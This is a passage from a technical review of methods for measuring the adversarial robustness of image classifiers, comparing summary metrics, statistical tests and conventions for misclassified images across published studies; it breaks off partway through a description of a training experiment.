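Model B shows why the factor ρ(0) matters. Its six correctly classified images have distances of 5, 5, 8, 8, 9 and 9, so ε₀ is 9. Suppose a weaker attack finds distances of 6, 6, 9, 9, 9 and 9. The areas are 4.8 for the weaker attack and 4.4 for the combined curve, so the local optimality is (5.4 − 4.8) / (5.4 − 4.4) = 0.6. If we forgot the clean accuracy and used 9 in place of 5.4, the four images that B misclassifies without any attack would inflate the score to 4.2/4.6, or about 0.91.

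Cinà and colleagues also warn that areas under the curve are not directly comparable between models with different clean accuracies, and they repeated the warning in 2025. They are right if the area is supposed to measure the attack, or fragility alone. But for someone choosing a model, an image that the model gets wrong without an attack is as much a failure as any other, so the area should include it.

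Counting errors as zero has its own drawback when the distances are summarized by their median. ALP, one of the defended ImageNet models that Dong and colleagues tested, had a clean accuracy of 49.0%. More than half of its distances are therefore zero, so its median is zero no matter how well it resists attacks on the other images. The robustness curve still shows how accuracy on those images falls as the perturbation budget grows.

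### Clean accuracy and common images

The simplest remedy is to publish the clean accuracy next to any result that leaves errors out, so that readers can undo the division. At 7/255, B keeps 66.7% of its correct answers, and multiplying by its clean accuracy of 60% gives its robust accuracy of 40%. The same multiplication converts B's mean from 7.33 to 4.4. It does not work for the median, which, with errors left out, is the budget at which robust accuracy falls below half the clean accuracy (45% for A and 30% for B). Readers need the whole curve to convert the median.

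A second remedy is to compare the models only on images that all of them classify correctly. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) does this to test whether an extra component in front of a network changes the distance to the nearest adversarial example. It reports average distances for 1,000 test images that the networks under all four approaches label correctly, both with and without the component, so a difference in the averages can't come from a difference in the images.

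If the lists of distances for A and B are in the same image order, both models classify the last six images correctly. On those six, the mean distance is 7.5 for A and 7.3 for B, and the median is 7.5 for A and 8 for B. The large lead B had when errors were left out almost disappears, so most of it came from the choice of images.

A common set still excludes the three images that A gets right and B gets wrong, so the clean accuracies should be reported with this comparison too. A common set becomes less useful as the number of models grows. For Dong and colleagues' eight CIFAR-10 classifiers, it could contain at most 66.3% of the test images, and adding one more weak model could change every model's score. It is best for comparing two models, or one model before and after a change. For a leaderboard, counting errors as zero is better because each model's score depends only on that model.

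### Which convention papers use

Most evaluations that draw a robustness curve or report a median distance assign a distance of zero to inputs the model already misclassifies. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) states this rule explicitly, as do Pintor and colleagues, who attribute it to Brendel and colleagues.

| Source | Treatment of images the model already misclassifies |
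|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (DeepFool) | Distance to any change in the model's own label |
| Carlini and Wagner | Left out on ImageNet; no exclusion stated for MNIST or CIFAR-10 |
| Schott and colleagues | Distance zero |
| Brendel and colleagues | Distance zero, according to Pintor and colleagues |
| Pintor and colleagues | Distance zero |
| Dong and colleagues | Errors in the accuracy; left out of the untargeted attack success rate |
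| Cinà and colleagues (AttackBench) | Included in the curve, which starts at clean accuracy |
| Bosman and colleagues | Left out |
| RobustBench | Errors in the robust accuracy |

Whether to count inputs the model already misclassifies hardly matters for Schott and colleagues, because five of their six MNIST models have clean accuracies between 98.5% and 99.1%. The adversarially trained model has a robust accuracy of 88% at their ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and leaving out the few clean inputs it misclassifies would raise that to only 89%.

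Counting misclassified inputs may matter more for Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 results, since their network is only 80% accurate on clean images. They report an average ℓ2 distance of 0.17 when the attacker can pick the easiest wrong class. If a fifth of their 1,000 images counted as zero, the average for the rest would be about 0.21.

Papers define "attack success rate" differently. Dong and colleagues divide by the number of correctly classified images, while Cinà and colleagues divide by the number of all images. For a model with a clean accuracy of 80% and a robust accuracy of 40%, the attack success rate is 50% by the first definition and 60% by the second. Subtracting the success rate from 100% gives the robust accuracy only under the second definition, so readers need to know which one a paper used.

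Attack software can also determine this choice without the evaluator noticing. FMN uses the true label, so it returns a distance of zero for an image the classifier already gets wrong. DeepFool starts from the predicted label and changes the image until that label changes, so it returns a positive distance for the same image. An evaluator who runs both attacks and keeps the smaller distance gets zero, but one who runs DeepFool alone has to set the distances of misclassified images to zero afterwards. An evaluator can quickly check which convention the software follows by running it on an image the classifier is known to mislabel and looking at the distance it returns.

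## Comparing whole distributions of distances

Unlike a score at one budget, the full list of distances shows how close the most fragile images are to an error and how much the distances vary across images. But a list from 100 or 1,000 images covers only a sample, and a different sample would give somewhat different distances. Before interpreting a difference between two lists, an evaluator needs to know how large a difference chance alone can produce.

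### Twelve MNIST networks

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed study of such lists. They used the k-binary search, the twelve MNIST networks, and the 100 training and 100 test images described earlier, leaving out misclassified images. The networks all had standard training and were fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

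Two of the networks, which go by the names net and relu_4_1024, show what a single score can hide. These are their results on the training images under ℓ∞:

| Network | Smallest critical ε | Mean critical ε | Robust accuracy at 0.012 | Robust accuracy at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| net | 0.013 | 0.042 | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 93% | 66% |

At a budget of 0.012, which is common in verification research, the network net scores highest because it has no very fragile images. But its distances are close together, and half are below 0.04. relu_4_1024 has a few fragile images but the highest median of all twelve networks. Bosman and colleagues found no clear relationship between a network's smallest distance and its median, so a score at a small budget is a poor guide to the rest of the distribution.

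### The log-normal shape

If the distribution of distances always had the same shape, an evaluator could measure a few images and calculate the rest of the curve. Bosman and colleagues propose the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances form a bell curve. The distances have a long tail, with a few images much farther from an error than most. The mean and standard deviation of the logarithms determine the whole curve.

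They checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two cumulative distributions. One is F̂(ε), the share of measured distances up to ε, and the other is the share F(ε) that the proposed shape predicts. The test uses the largest vertical gap between them:

D = the largest value of |F̂(ε) − F(ε)| over all ε

If the n distances come from F, D exceeds about 1.36/√n only 5% of the time, so a larger gap is grounds for rejecting the proposed shape. With 100 images, the threshold is about 13.6 percentage points.

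All twelve networks except net_256x4 passed. This is weak support for the log-normal shape, because many other shapes would also pass with a threshold of 13.6 points. For example, the distances for net_256x6 have a mean of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.035. A log-normal distribution with these values differs by at most about 9 points from a normal distribution with the same values, and by at most 4 points from a gamma distribution, another common skewed shape. A test on a hundred images will often fail to distinguish the three.

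Fitting the curve to the data weakens the support further. The threshold of 1.36/√n is valid only if F is chosen before seeing the distances. If the mean and standard deviation come from the same 100 distances, the fitted curve is bound to lie close to them, and the correct threshold, Lilliefors', is only about 8.9 points. Bosman and colleagues describe the log-normal curves in their plots as fitted to the 100 images. A network with a gap of 11 points would therefore fail the corrected test, even though it would pass the ordinary one.

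Bosman and colleagues also measured five of the networks on 400 other training images. The distances looked much like those from the first 100, but the log-normal shape failed the test. They attribute this to the test being too conservative with large samples, but a conservative test rejects too rarely. More likely, the threshold, which falls to 6.8 points at 400 images, was low enough to reveal a mismatch that 100 images could not. Rounding may also have contributed, because the search records distances in steps of 0.002, and nearly 7% of the least robust network's images can fall in one step.

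*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) had earlier reported that approximate distances follow a normal distribution for 25 networks but not for 9 others. Bosman and colleagues present their result as contradicting this. But both papers treat failing to reject a distribution as evidence for it, and the same modest sample could pass tests for both distributions.

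### Training images and test images

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can also compare two samples with each other. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the twelve networks, and suggest that the training images are enough to judge a network's robustness.

With 100 images on each side, however, the threshold is about 19 points, so the test would often miss a 15-point difference. The mean distance is also smaller on the test images for ten networks and the same for the other two. All twelve use the same 200 images, so this could just mean that the first 100 test images happen to be harder.

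In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues (2024) tested three of the twelve networks on a larger sample of 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. They did find a significant difference between the training and test distributions for net, but not for the other two networks. Evaluators should therefore use test images, as they would for clean accuracy.

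### The same image in different networks

Two networks can have identical curves and still fail on different images. Bosman and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of networks to see how often networks agree. The correlation is 1 if both networks put the images in the same order of distance and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The average correlation was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, and it was lower on test images for 61 of the 66 pairs. The correlation between relu_6_100 and relu_6_200, two networks of similar design, was 0.82 on training images. Between net and relu_4_1024, it was only 0.18 on training images and 0.13 on test images.

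How hard an image is to attack therefore depends on more than the image itself. Neither curve shows the distances for individual images, so someone who needs particular images to be safe, such as pictures of one important road sign, has to compare the two distances for each of them.

### Networks with adversarial training

The twelve networks had no defence, so few people would need to choose among them for robustness. Bosman and colleagues later tested adversarially trained networks and convolutional networks, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The table shows how many passed the log-normal test on test images.

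| Networks | Passed | Failed | Test not valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial training | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, all designs | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The test is not valid when the verifier gives some images a critical ε of zero, because a log-normal distribution is defined only for positive values. The three traffic-sign networks that passed were the FGSM-trained and PGD-trained versions of one design and the PGD-trained version of the other.

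The four failures in the first row are the most informative. The verifier left an average uncertainty of only about 0.003 in each distance, so the mismatch must come mostly from the distances themselves. For the convolutional MNIST networks, the average uncertainty was between 0.006 and 0.053, and the odd shapes may partly reflect where the verifier ran out of time. The five passes on CIFAR-10 are very weak evidence because each rests on only 17 to 49 images. With 17 images, even a gap of 30 points is not enough to reject a shape.

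Verification also became much harder after training on PGD attacks. For the MNIST network nn, queries near the decision boundary failed for 5% of the test images after standard training and 35% after PGD training. For one traffic-sign network with PGD training, they failed for 85%. Bosman and colleagues therefore left the CIFAR-10 networks and the convolutional traffic-sign networks out of further analysis.

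Where the distances are reliable, they show that adversarial training helps some images more than others. PGD training raised the mean distance of relu_4_1024 on test images from 0.073 to 0.290, but the smallest distance rose only from 0.005 to 0.007, a single step of the search. The distances do not reflect the drop in the network's clean accuracy from 94.1% to 78.2%.

### Differences between classes

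An overall robustness curve is an average of the curves for each class. If a network has a robust accuracy of 65% on nine of ten equally common classes and 15% on the tenth, its overall robust accuracy is 60%, which does not show that one class is much weaker than the rest.

Bosman, Münz and colleagues compared distances between MNIST digits, using 100 training and 100 test images of each digit. The distances differed significantly between digits for most of the networks, even when clean accuracy was balanced. The pattern also depended on the network. For the digits 2 and 6, the distributions differed significantly between all three networks, and images of a 6 that were easy to attack in one network were not necessarily easy to attack in another.

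They also measured how large a change it takes to turn a 9 into each of the other digits, and these distances differed significantly for most of the target digits. This matters when some mistakes are worse than others. They point out that mistaking a 130 km/h sign for a stop sign is far more serious than mistaking it for a 120 km/h sign. The minimal adversarial distance is the smallest of these targeted distances, so it doesn't show how large a change would cause the dangerous mistake.

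Splitting the data by class makes chance differences a bigger problem. Ten classes give 45 pairs to compare, and at the usual 5% significance level, about two pairs will appear to differ even if all the classes are the same. A CIFAR-10 evaluation with 1,000 images has about 100 per class, so a robust accuracy of 50% for one class has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

### Differences between training runs

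A number called the seed fixes the random choices made in training a network, such as its initial parameters and the order of the images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, used standard training on ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. They gave a verifier five minutes per query to prove that each of 100 test images was safe.

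| ℓ∞ budget | Mean share of images proved safe | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The networks' clean accuracies were almost the same, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. All the networks were tested on the same 100 images, so the choice of images can't explain the spread.

These figures look less extreme as distances. Mean accuracy falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the budget, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to moving the curve sideways by only about 0.001, or a quarter of 1/255. This small shift makes a huge difference to scores at a single budget because that budget falls on the steepest part of the curve. Plotting the ten curves together would show how small the shift is.

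Part of the spread may also come from the verifier. The twelve networks that Bosman, Berger and colleagues tested had mean proved distances of 0.027 to 0.068 on test images, several times the budgets here. Some of the images that were proved safe at smaller budgets but not at 0.008 were probably still safe at 0.008 but too hard to verify in five minutes.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, trained MNIST networks with five seeds and used an attack to measure ℓ2 distances. The distance for one image varied less between seeds than the distances for different images varied within one network, so they considered one seed per CIFAR-10 model sufficient. This result is compatible with the previous one, since a shift in distances between seeds can be small compared with the differences between images and still move many images across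 a particular budget.

Le and Cao list eleven papers on certified robustness that report improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, and conclude that the results are unconvincing. This conclusion is too sweeping, because those papers propose methods for making networks more robust, whereas the ten MNIST networks had no such training. Robust accuracy under attack can also be much steadier. For example, it differed by about half a point across repeated SORA runs. But the burden of proof is still on the papers. If seeds did vary by 28.9 points, the average of ten runs would still have a standard error of 9 points.

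Le and Cao tested whether a developer could train ten networks and keep the best. They split the 100 images into halves and correlated the networks' scores on them. For MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.97, so a network that did well on one half did well on the other. For pictures of frost on Mars, it fell as low as 0.31, but with only ten networks, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The frost networks also differed by only about 6 points at that budget, a difference that 100 images can barely detect.

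A claim that one training method is better than another requires results from several seeds for each method. Someone buying one particular network can measure it directly, so its seed is irrelevant.

### Error bars for a curve

At a single budget, robust accuracy is a simple proportion. If its true value is p and the evaluator tests n images chosen at random, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

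For a robust accuracy of 50% measured on 1,000 images, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far, 3.1 points, in each direction.

That interval is valid for one budget chosen in advance. A curve has many budgets, and the chance that at least one of them falls outside its own interval is well above 5%. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band that holds for all budgets at once:

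probability that the measured and true curves differ by more than t anywhere ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 40/(2n)), or about 1.36/√n. This is the same threshold as in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which also depends on the largest gap between two curves. The inequality holds for any distribution of distances, with any number of images at distance zero.

| Images | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval at one budget | 95% band for the whole curve |
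|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | ± 9.8 points | ± 13.6 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | ± 4.9 points | ± 6.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ± 3.1 points | ± 4.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ± 1.0 point | ± 1.4 points |

The band accounts only for the random choice of images in the sample. If the attack is weak, the whole band is too high, and adding images won't lower it.

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Margin*, tested how many images are needed to tell real networks apart by robustness. They compared three MNIST networks by the perturbation budget that 95% of correctly classified images withstand. In a sample of 100 distances, the 95% confidence interval for this budget runs from the second smallest distance to the eleventh smallest. They needed at least 200 images to identify the better network reliably without assuming a shape for the distribution of distances,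 and about 100 when they assumed it was log-normal. The smaller sample saves a lot of time when a verifier needs hours per image, but the log-normal assumption failed for all four fully connected MNIST networks with adversarial training.

Sampling can also support a guarantee about confident predictions. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) considers images on which the network is confident but a small change alters its answer. If a large enough random sample contains none, such images are probably rare among new images too. The guarantee covers every combination of distance and confidence at once, and the required sample size does not depend on the size of the images or the network. By the paper's formula, a sample of about 1,060 images is enough to be 95% sure that such images make up less than 5% of new ones.

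### Two models on the same images

Suppose model A has a robust accuracy of 52% at some budget and model B has 49%. If each was tested on a separate set of 1,000 images, the difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the 3-point lead could easily be due to chance.

Evaluators usually attack both models on the same images, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Images that both models withstand, or that both fail on, do not affect the difference. Only the images on which they disagree matter. Let b be the number that only A withstands and c the number that only B withstands. McNemar's test compares b and c. If the models are equally robust, then

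(b − c)/√(b + c)

should lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. A's lead of 3 points means that b − c = 30. If b is 80 and c is 50, the result is 30/√130 = 2.6, which is significant. If b is 215 and c is 185, the lead is the same but the result is only 1.5.

Readers cannot get b and c from a paper that reports only the two accuracies. For example, I3 leads I4 by 2.8 points on 1,000 ImageNet images. The unpaired comparison requires a lead of about 4.4 points, but a paired one might confirm the difference. Publishing the distance for every image would let anyone check. Pairing helps most when two models fail on similar images, so it would help little for net and relu_4_1024, whose distances hardly correlate.

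The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes that each model was tested on different images, so it is the wrong test for curves measured on the same images. A simple replacement is to decide at random, for each image, whether to swap the two models' distances, then recalculate the largest gap between the curves, and repeat this several thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled gaps are at least as large as the original gap, the difference is significant.

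### When a crossing is real

To claim that two curves cross, an evaluator has to show that the lead on each side of the crossing is larger than that lead's margin of error. In the ten-image example, model B leads model A by one image at 7/255, which would prove nothing about real models.

If the evaluator chose both budgets in advance, McNemar's test at each is enough. Choosing them after looking at the curves is riskier, because the evaluator will tend to pick the widest gaps. In that case, a safe rule for 1,000 images is to require a lead of at least 9.4 points on each side, which allows for both curves being off by the maximum at once.

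The results of Bosman, Münz and colleagues are an example. With 1,000 images, the network net has higher adversarial accuracy than the network relu_4_1024 at a budget of 0.012 (94.8% to 93.9%), but lower accuracy at 0.04 (40.4% to 71.9%). The difference at 0.04 is far too large to be sampling error. The difference at 0.012 is nine images, which would be statistically significant only if the networks disagreed on no more than about 20. They fail on 52 and 61 images at that budget, so they would have to share at least 46 failures, which is very unlikely when their distances are so weakly correlated.

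The clean accuracies establish a crossing, which these two budgets alone do not. On all 10,000 MNIST test images, net scores 99.6% and relu_4_1024 scores 94.1%, a lead of 5.5 points with a margin of error of about half a point. The curves must cross somewhere between zero and 0.04, but these figures don't show whether they cross before or after 0.012. The result applies to these two trained networks. To show that two training methods produce curves that cross, an evaluator would have to find the same reversal across several seeds.

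## Reducing a curve to one number

A leaderboard needs one score per model, and even evaluators who publish the whole curve often have to quote a single number. The two oldest alternatives to robust accuracy at a fixed budget are the median and mean minimal adversarial distance, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes as a common way to define robustness. Neither requires a reference budget, but each depends on some parts of the curve more than others.

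### The median distance

On the robustness curve, the median distance is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. A benchmark with a reference budget instead reports the accuracy at that budget.

Schott and colleagues preferred the median because it needs no threshold, which could bias the results, and because a few extreme distances hardly affect it. They enter a failed attack as an infinite distance, which would make the mean infinite but barely moves the median. Three of their MNIST models show how the median and a fixed ℓ∞ budget can disagree:

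| Model | Median distance | Robust accuracy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 0.34 | 88% |
| Binary ABS | 0.44 | 77% |
| Binary CNN | 0.34 | 64% |

Binary ABS, their own model, rounds every pixel to black or white, then reproduces the image as each digit and picks the closest match. Binary CNN is an ordinary convolutional network with the same rounding step.

Schott and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the first two models to the threshold. They say that Mądry and colleagues trained their network for a budget of 0.3, and that a threshold of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS. The adversarially trained network's accuracy falls 38 points between 0.30 and 0.34, which supports their explanation.

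But the median can also hide large differences between models. The adversarially trained network and Binary CNN have equal medians, yet the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at 0.3 is 24 points higher, so someone who expects attacks of up to 0.3 has a clear reason to choose it.

The median also moves the comparison to larger budgets as models improve. C6, one of the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested, still has a robust accuracy of 66.7% at 8/255, so its median must be larger than the budget it was trained for. A very robust model's median could even be a budget at which people no longer recognise the images. Any model with a clean accuracy below 50% has a median of zero.

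Where the curve is nearly flat at 50%, a small change in the data can change the median a lot. Model B from the ten-image example has a median of 5 and a mean of 4.4 (in units of 1/255). If one of its two images at distance 5 had been at distance 8 instead, the median would have risen to 6.5 but the mean only to 4.7. The median is stable when the curve is steep. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of robust accuracy near 50% is 1.6 points. Dividing this by the slope of the curve gives the standard error of the median, which is only about 0.002 for the adversarially trained MNIST network.

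The median distance changes little when an attack fails on a few images, but it is overestimated when the attack is too weak on most of them. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median ℓ2 distance above 5 for their MNIST network. Schott and colleagues lowered the estimate to 1.4 with stronger attacks, and Brendel and colleagues later lowered it to 1.15.

Brendel and colleagues used the median distance to compare attacks under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, they gave each network its own budget, chosen so that the best attack left an accuracy of roughly 50%. These budgets ranged from 0.33 for the adversarially trained MNIST network to 0.0006 for an undefended ImageNet network. This is a sensible way to compare attacks, because differences between them are hard to see when accuracy is close to zero or to its clean value. The resulting accuracies can't be used to rank the networks, since they are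 all about 50%, but at least one public competition has ranked models by their median distance.

### The mean distance

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported an early version of the mean for DeepFool, the average relative distance. They divided each distance by the ℓ2 norm of the image, which makes small pictures and large photographs easier to compare. This also gives dark images more influence than bright ones, because dark images have pixel values closer to zero and therefore smaller norms.

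Dividing each distance by the image's ℓ2 norm can change which network ranks higher. Suppose a test set has one dark image with norm 10 and one bright image with norm 30. Network P has a distance of 0.6 on both, while network Q has 0.3 on the dark image and 1.2 on the bright one. Q has the larger plain mean (0.75 to 0.6), but P has the larger mean relative distance (0.040 to 0.035). A fixed ℓ2 budget is the same for bright and dark images, so the plain mean matches a robustness curve better.

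The choice of statistic can matter as much as the attack. On ImageNet, DeepFool put CaffeNet ahead of GoogLeNet, but FGSM put GoogLeNet ahead (0.047 to 0.035). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that imprecise attacks can lead to misleading conclusions about robustness. Imprecision probably explains part of the reversal, but the statistics also differ. The FGSM figure is the smallest budget that made 90% of the images fail, so it describes the most robust tenth of the images, while the DeepFool figure describes the average image.

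The plain mean has the opposite weakness to the median, since a few very large distances can dominate it. If model A's most robust image withstood changes of up to 40 instead of 10, the model's mean would rise from 5.4 to 8.4. Its median would stay at 5.5, and its robust accuracy at every budget below 10 would not change.

### Why the area equals the mean

Evaluators who draw the whole curve often report the area under it. If errors count as zero, this area is exactly the mean distance.

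To see why, take a single image with distance d. It counts as correct at every budget below d and as wrong from d onwards, so its own curve is a rectangle with height 1 and width d. The area of that rectangle is d. The robustness curve for N images is the average of their N rectangles, and the area under an average is the average of the areas:

∫ ρ(ε) dε = (d(x₁) + d(x₂) + … + d(x_N)) / N, with the integral running from zero to infinity

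A misclassified image has a rectangle of width zero, so it adds nothing to the area. The ten-image example confirms that the area under each model's curve equals its mean distance. Each robust accuracy in the table for model A holds for one step of the budget, so the area is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 5.4. Model B keeps 60% for five steps, 40% for three and 20% for one, so its area is 3.0 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 4.4.

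The area therefore contains no information that the mean lacks, and like the mean, it doesn't show at which budgets a model is accurate. A model that keeps 90% accuracy up to a budget of 4 and then drops to zero has an area of 3.6, and so does one that keeps 45% up to 8. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues turn the area into a score between 0 and 1. They call it AUREC, short for area under the robustness evaluation curve, and compute their Defense Optimality Index from it in three steps:

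1. For each test image, find the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. These distances belong to an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one.
2. Draw the curve of that imaginary model, the defence frontier. Call the budget at which it reaches zero ε_def.
3. Integrate each model's curve from zero to ε_def, and divide the result by the area under the frontier.

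No model has a larger distance than the frontier on any image, so every curve has reached zero by ε_def. Integrating up to that point captures the whole area, which is the mean distance. It follows that

index of a model = mean distance of the model / mean distance of the frontier

The denominator is the same for every model, so the index ranks models exactly as their mean distances do. Adding or removing models changes the scale of the index but never the order of the remaining models.

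Models A and B show how much adding one model can change the index. If their distances are listed in the same image order, the frontier's mean is 5.5, so A has an index of 98% and B has 80%. Suppose a bad model is added that withstands changes of up to 12 on the first image and misclassifies the other nine. The frontier's mean rises to 6.7, and the index falls to 81% for A and 66% for B, although neither model has become less robust and A's mean is still 1.23 times B's.

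Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed pool so that later models can be scored against the same frontier. Comparing index values requires this, but publishing the mean distances would let readers compare models without a pool. It would also avoid the confusion of an index that can rise under a stronger attack, even though such an attack can only reduce the measured distances. C9's index under ℓ0 rose from 60.8% to 64.6% when the attacks received three times as many passes, because the frontier's mean fell by more than C9's.

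### How the index changes real rankings

Ranking models by the index instead of by robust accuracy at the reference budget changes the leading model in two of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 comparisons below and moves another model up eleven places. The robust accuracies come from the 12,000-pass ensembles.

| Data set and norm | Model | Robust accuracy at the reference budget | Rank there | Index | Rank by index |
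|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | C4 | 67.9% | 1 | 83.8% | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | C19 | 67.8% | 2 | 83.7% | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | C6 | 66.7% | 3 | 87.7% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | C8 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | I9 | 54.0% | 2 | 83.9% | 1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | I3 | 54.1% | 1 | 75.0% | 4 |

C6 also ranks third under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 66.5% accuracy against 67.8% for both C4 and C19. The index ranks C6 first, with a mean distance almost 5% larger than C4's. The gap at 8/255 is about a dozen images out of 1,000, so the index reorders models that were nearly tied at that budget.

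On ImageNet, the index shows a difference that accuracy at a single budget does not. I3 beats I9 by one image at 4/255, but I9's mean distance is 12% larger. The index also separates models whose accuracy has reached zero. C14, C15 and C16 all score 0.0% at 8/255 under ℓ∞, while their index values are 1.3%, 10.3% and 13.5%.

C8's rise to third place under ℓ2 is harder to interpret. At the reference budget of 0.5, its accuracy is eight points lower than C19's, but its mean distance is 24% larger. C8 had ℓ1 training, and its curve probably falls more slowly at larger budgets. Whether C8 deserves third place depends on whether anyone needs protection at those budgets, which can't be determined from the index.

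As Scionis and colleagues point out, the index produces a ranking without a reference budget. The ranking still isn't neutral, because the index gives equal weight to every budget up to ε_def, including those at which people can see the changes or no longer recognise the image.

### The budget that 95% of images withstand

Kielhöfer and colleagues proposed the robustness margin, a summary based on the fragile images. The evaluator chooses a share of failures to tolerate, such as 5%, and the margin is the largest budget that the remaining 95% of correctly classified images withstand. On a curve that covers only images classified correctly without perturbation, the margin is the budget at which the curve falls to 95%, whereas the median is the budget at which it falls to 50%.

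They argue that a tolerated failure rate is easier to choose than a perturbation budget, because engineers already work with such rates in quality control. The margin also has a direct meaning for a single image, since a correctly classified image has a 95% chance of withstanding any change up to that size. A mean gives no such assurance when the distances vary widely. The engineer still has to decide whether the resulting margin is large enough, which requires knowing which changes an attacker could make.

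Kielhöfer and colleagues point out that the tolerated rate also affects the ranking. At 5%, they found the MNIST networks net and relu_4_1024 equally robust, and both more robust than net_256x4. But at a budget of 0.04, relu_4_1024 has a robust accuracy of about 72% and net about 40%. At a higher tolerated rate, relu_4_1024 would have been clearly more robust than net.

Leaving out misclassified images matters even more for the margin than for the median. The clean accuracy of relu_4_1024 is 94.1%, so if errors counted as zero, more than 5% of its distances would be zero, and so would its margin. The network net, with a clean accuracy of 99.6%, would then have a clearly larger margin instead of tying. The most robust ℓ∞ model for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, which misclassifies 6.4% of unmodified images, would also have a margin of zero. On harder data sets, the margin is therefore useful only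 if it leaves errors out.

### Average certified radius

The strongest criticism of the mean distance comes from research on randomised smoothing, a way to build classifiers with provable robustness. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary network on each copy and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p, and p is at least one half, the smoothed classifier's answer provably stays the same under any ℓ2 change smaller than

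R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. R is the certified radius. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is about 0.64.

The average certified radius is the mean of R over the test set, with errors counted as zero. By the argument about rectangles, it is also the area under the certified accuracy curve, which gives, for each budget, the share of images classified correctly with a radius above it. The median is a poor alternative because it is zero for any method with clean accuracy below 50%, which included six of the seven training methods in one comparison on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.

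Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should stop using the average. They first prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average. Noise never changes its answer, so p = 1. Evaluators can't measure p exactly, so they run the classifier on N noisy copies of each image and use a lower confidence bound, which approaches 1 for this classifier as N grows. The certified radius R then grows without limit on every image of the class it always predicts.

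They illustrate this with two equally common classes and σ = 1. The constant classifier is right on half of the images. Its rival is right on all of them, with p = 0.9. The better average depends on the number of noisy copies:

| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | Classifier with p = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

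With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier has the higher average. At the usual 100,000 copies, its average is about 1.9, while the other classifier's cannot exceed 1.28.

The example proves the point in principle, but it depends on having only two classes. On CIFAR-10, a constant classifier is right on 10% of the images, and with 100,000 noisy copies of each image the largest possible radius is 3.8σ. For σ = 1, its average radius is therefore 0.38, below the 0.534 of the weakest real method in the comparison. Matching the best method's 0.844 would take roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ copies of each image.

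Their second argument is that the average favours easy images. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius about as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76. Near p = 1, a small gain in p can add more than 1,000 times as much to the radius as the same gain on a hard image. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the average, which treats equal gains in distance equally. An image whose radius rises from 2.3 to 3.0 has gained as much distance as one whose radius rises from zero to 0.7. The objection therefore depends on whether protection beyond 2.3 is worth as much as protection from small changes.

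### Training for the average

The most convincing evidence in the paper is an experiment. Sun and colleagues set out to raise the average by concentrating on easy images. They started from ordinary training with random noise and made three changes:

1. After a warm-up period, they discarded the training images with low p.
2. They showed the network the remaining images more often if their estimated radius was larger.
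3. They replaced random noise with nearby noise of the same size that fooled the network, so that it kept learning from images it already handled well.

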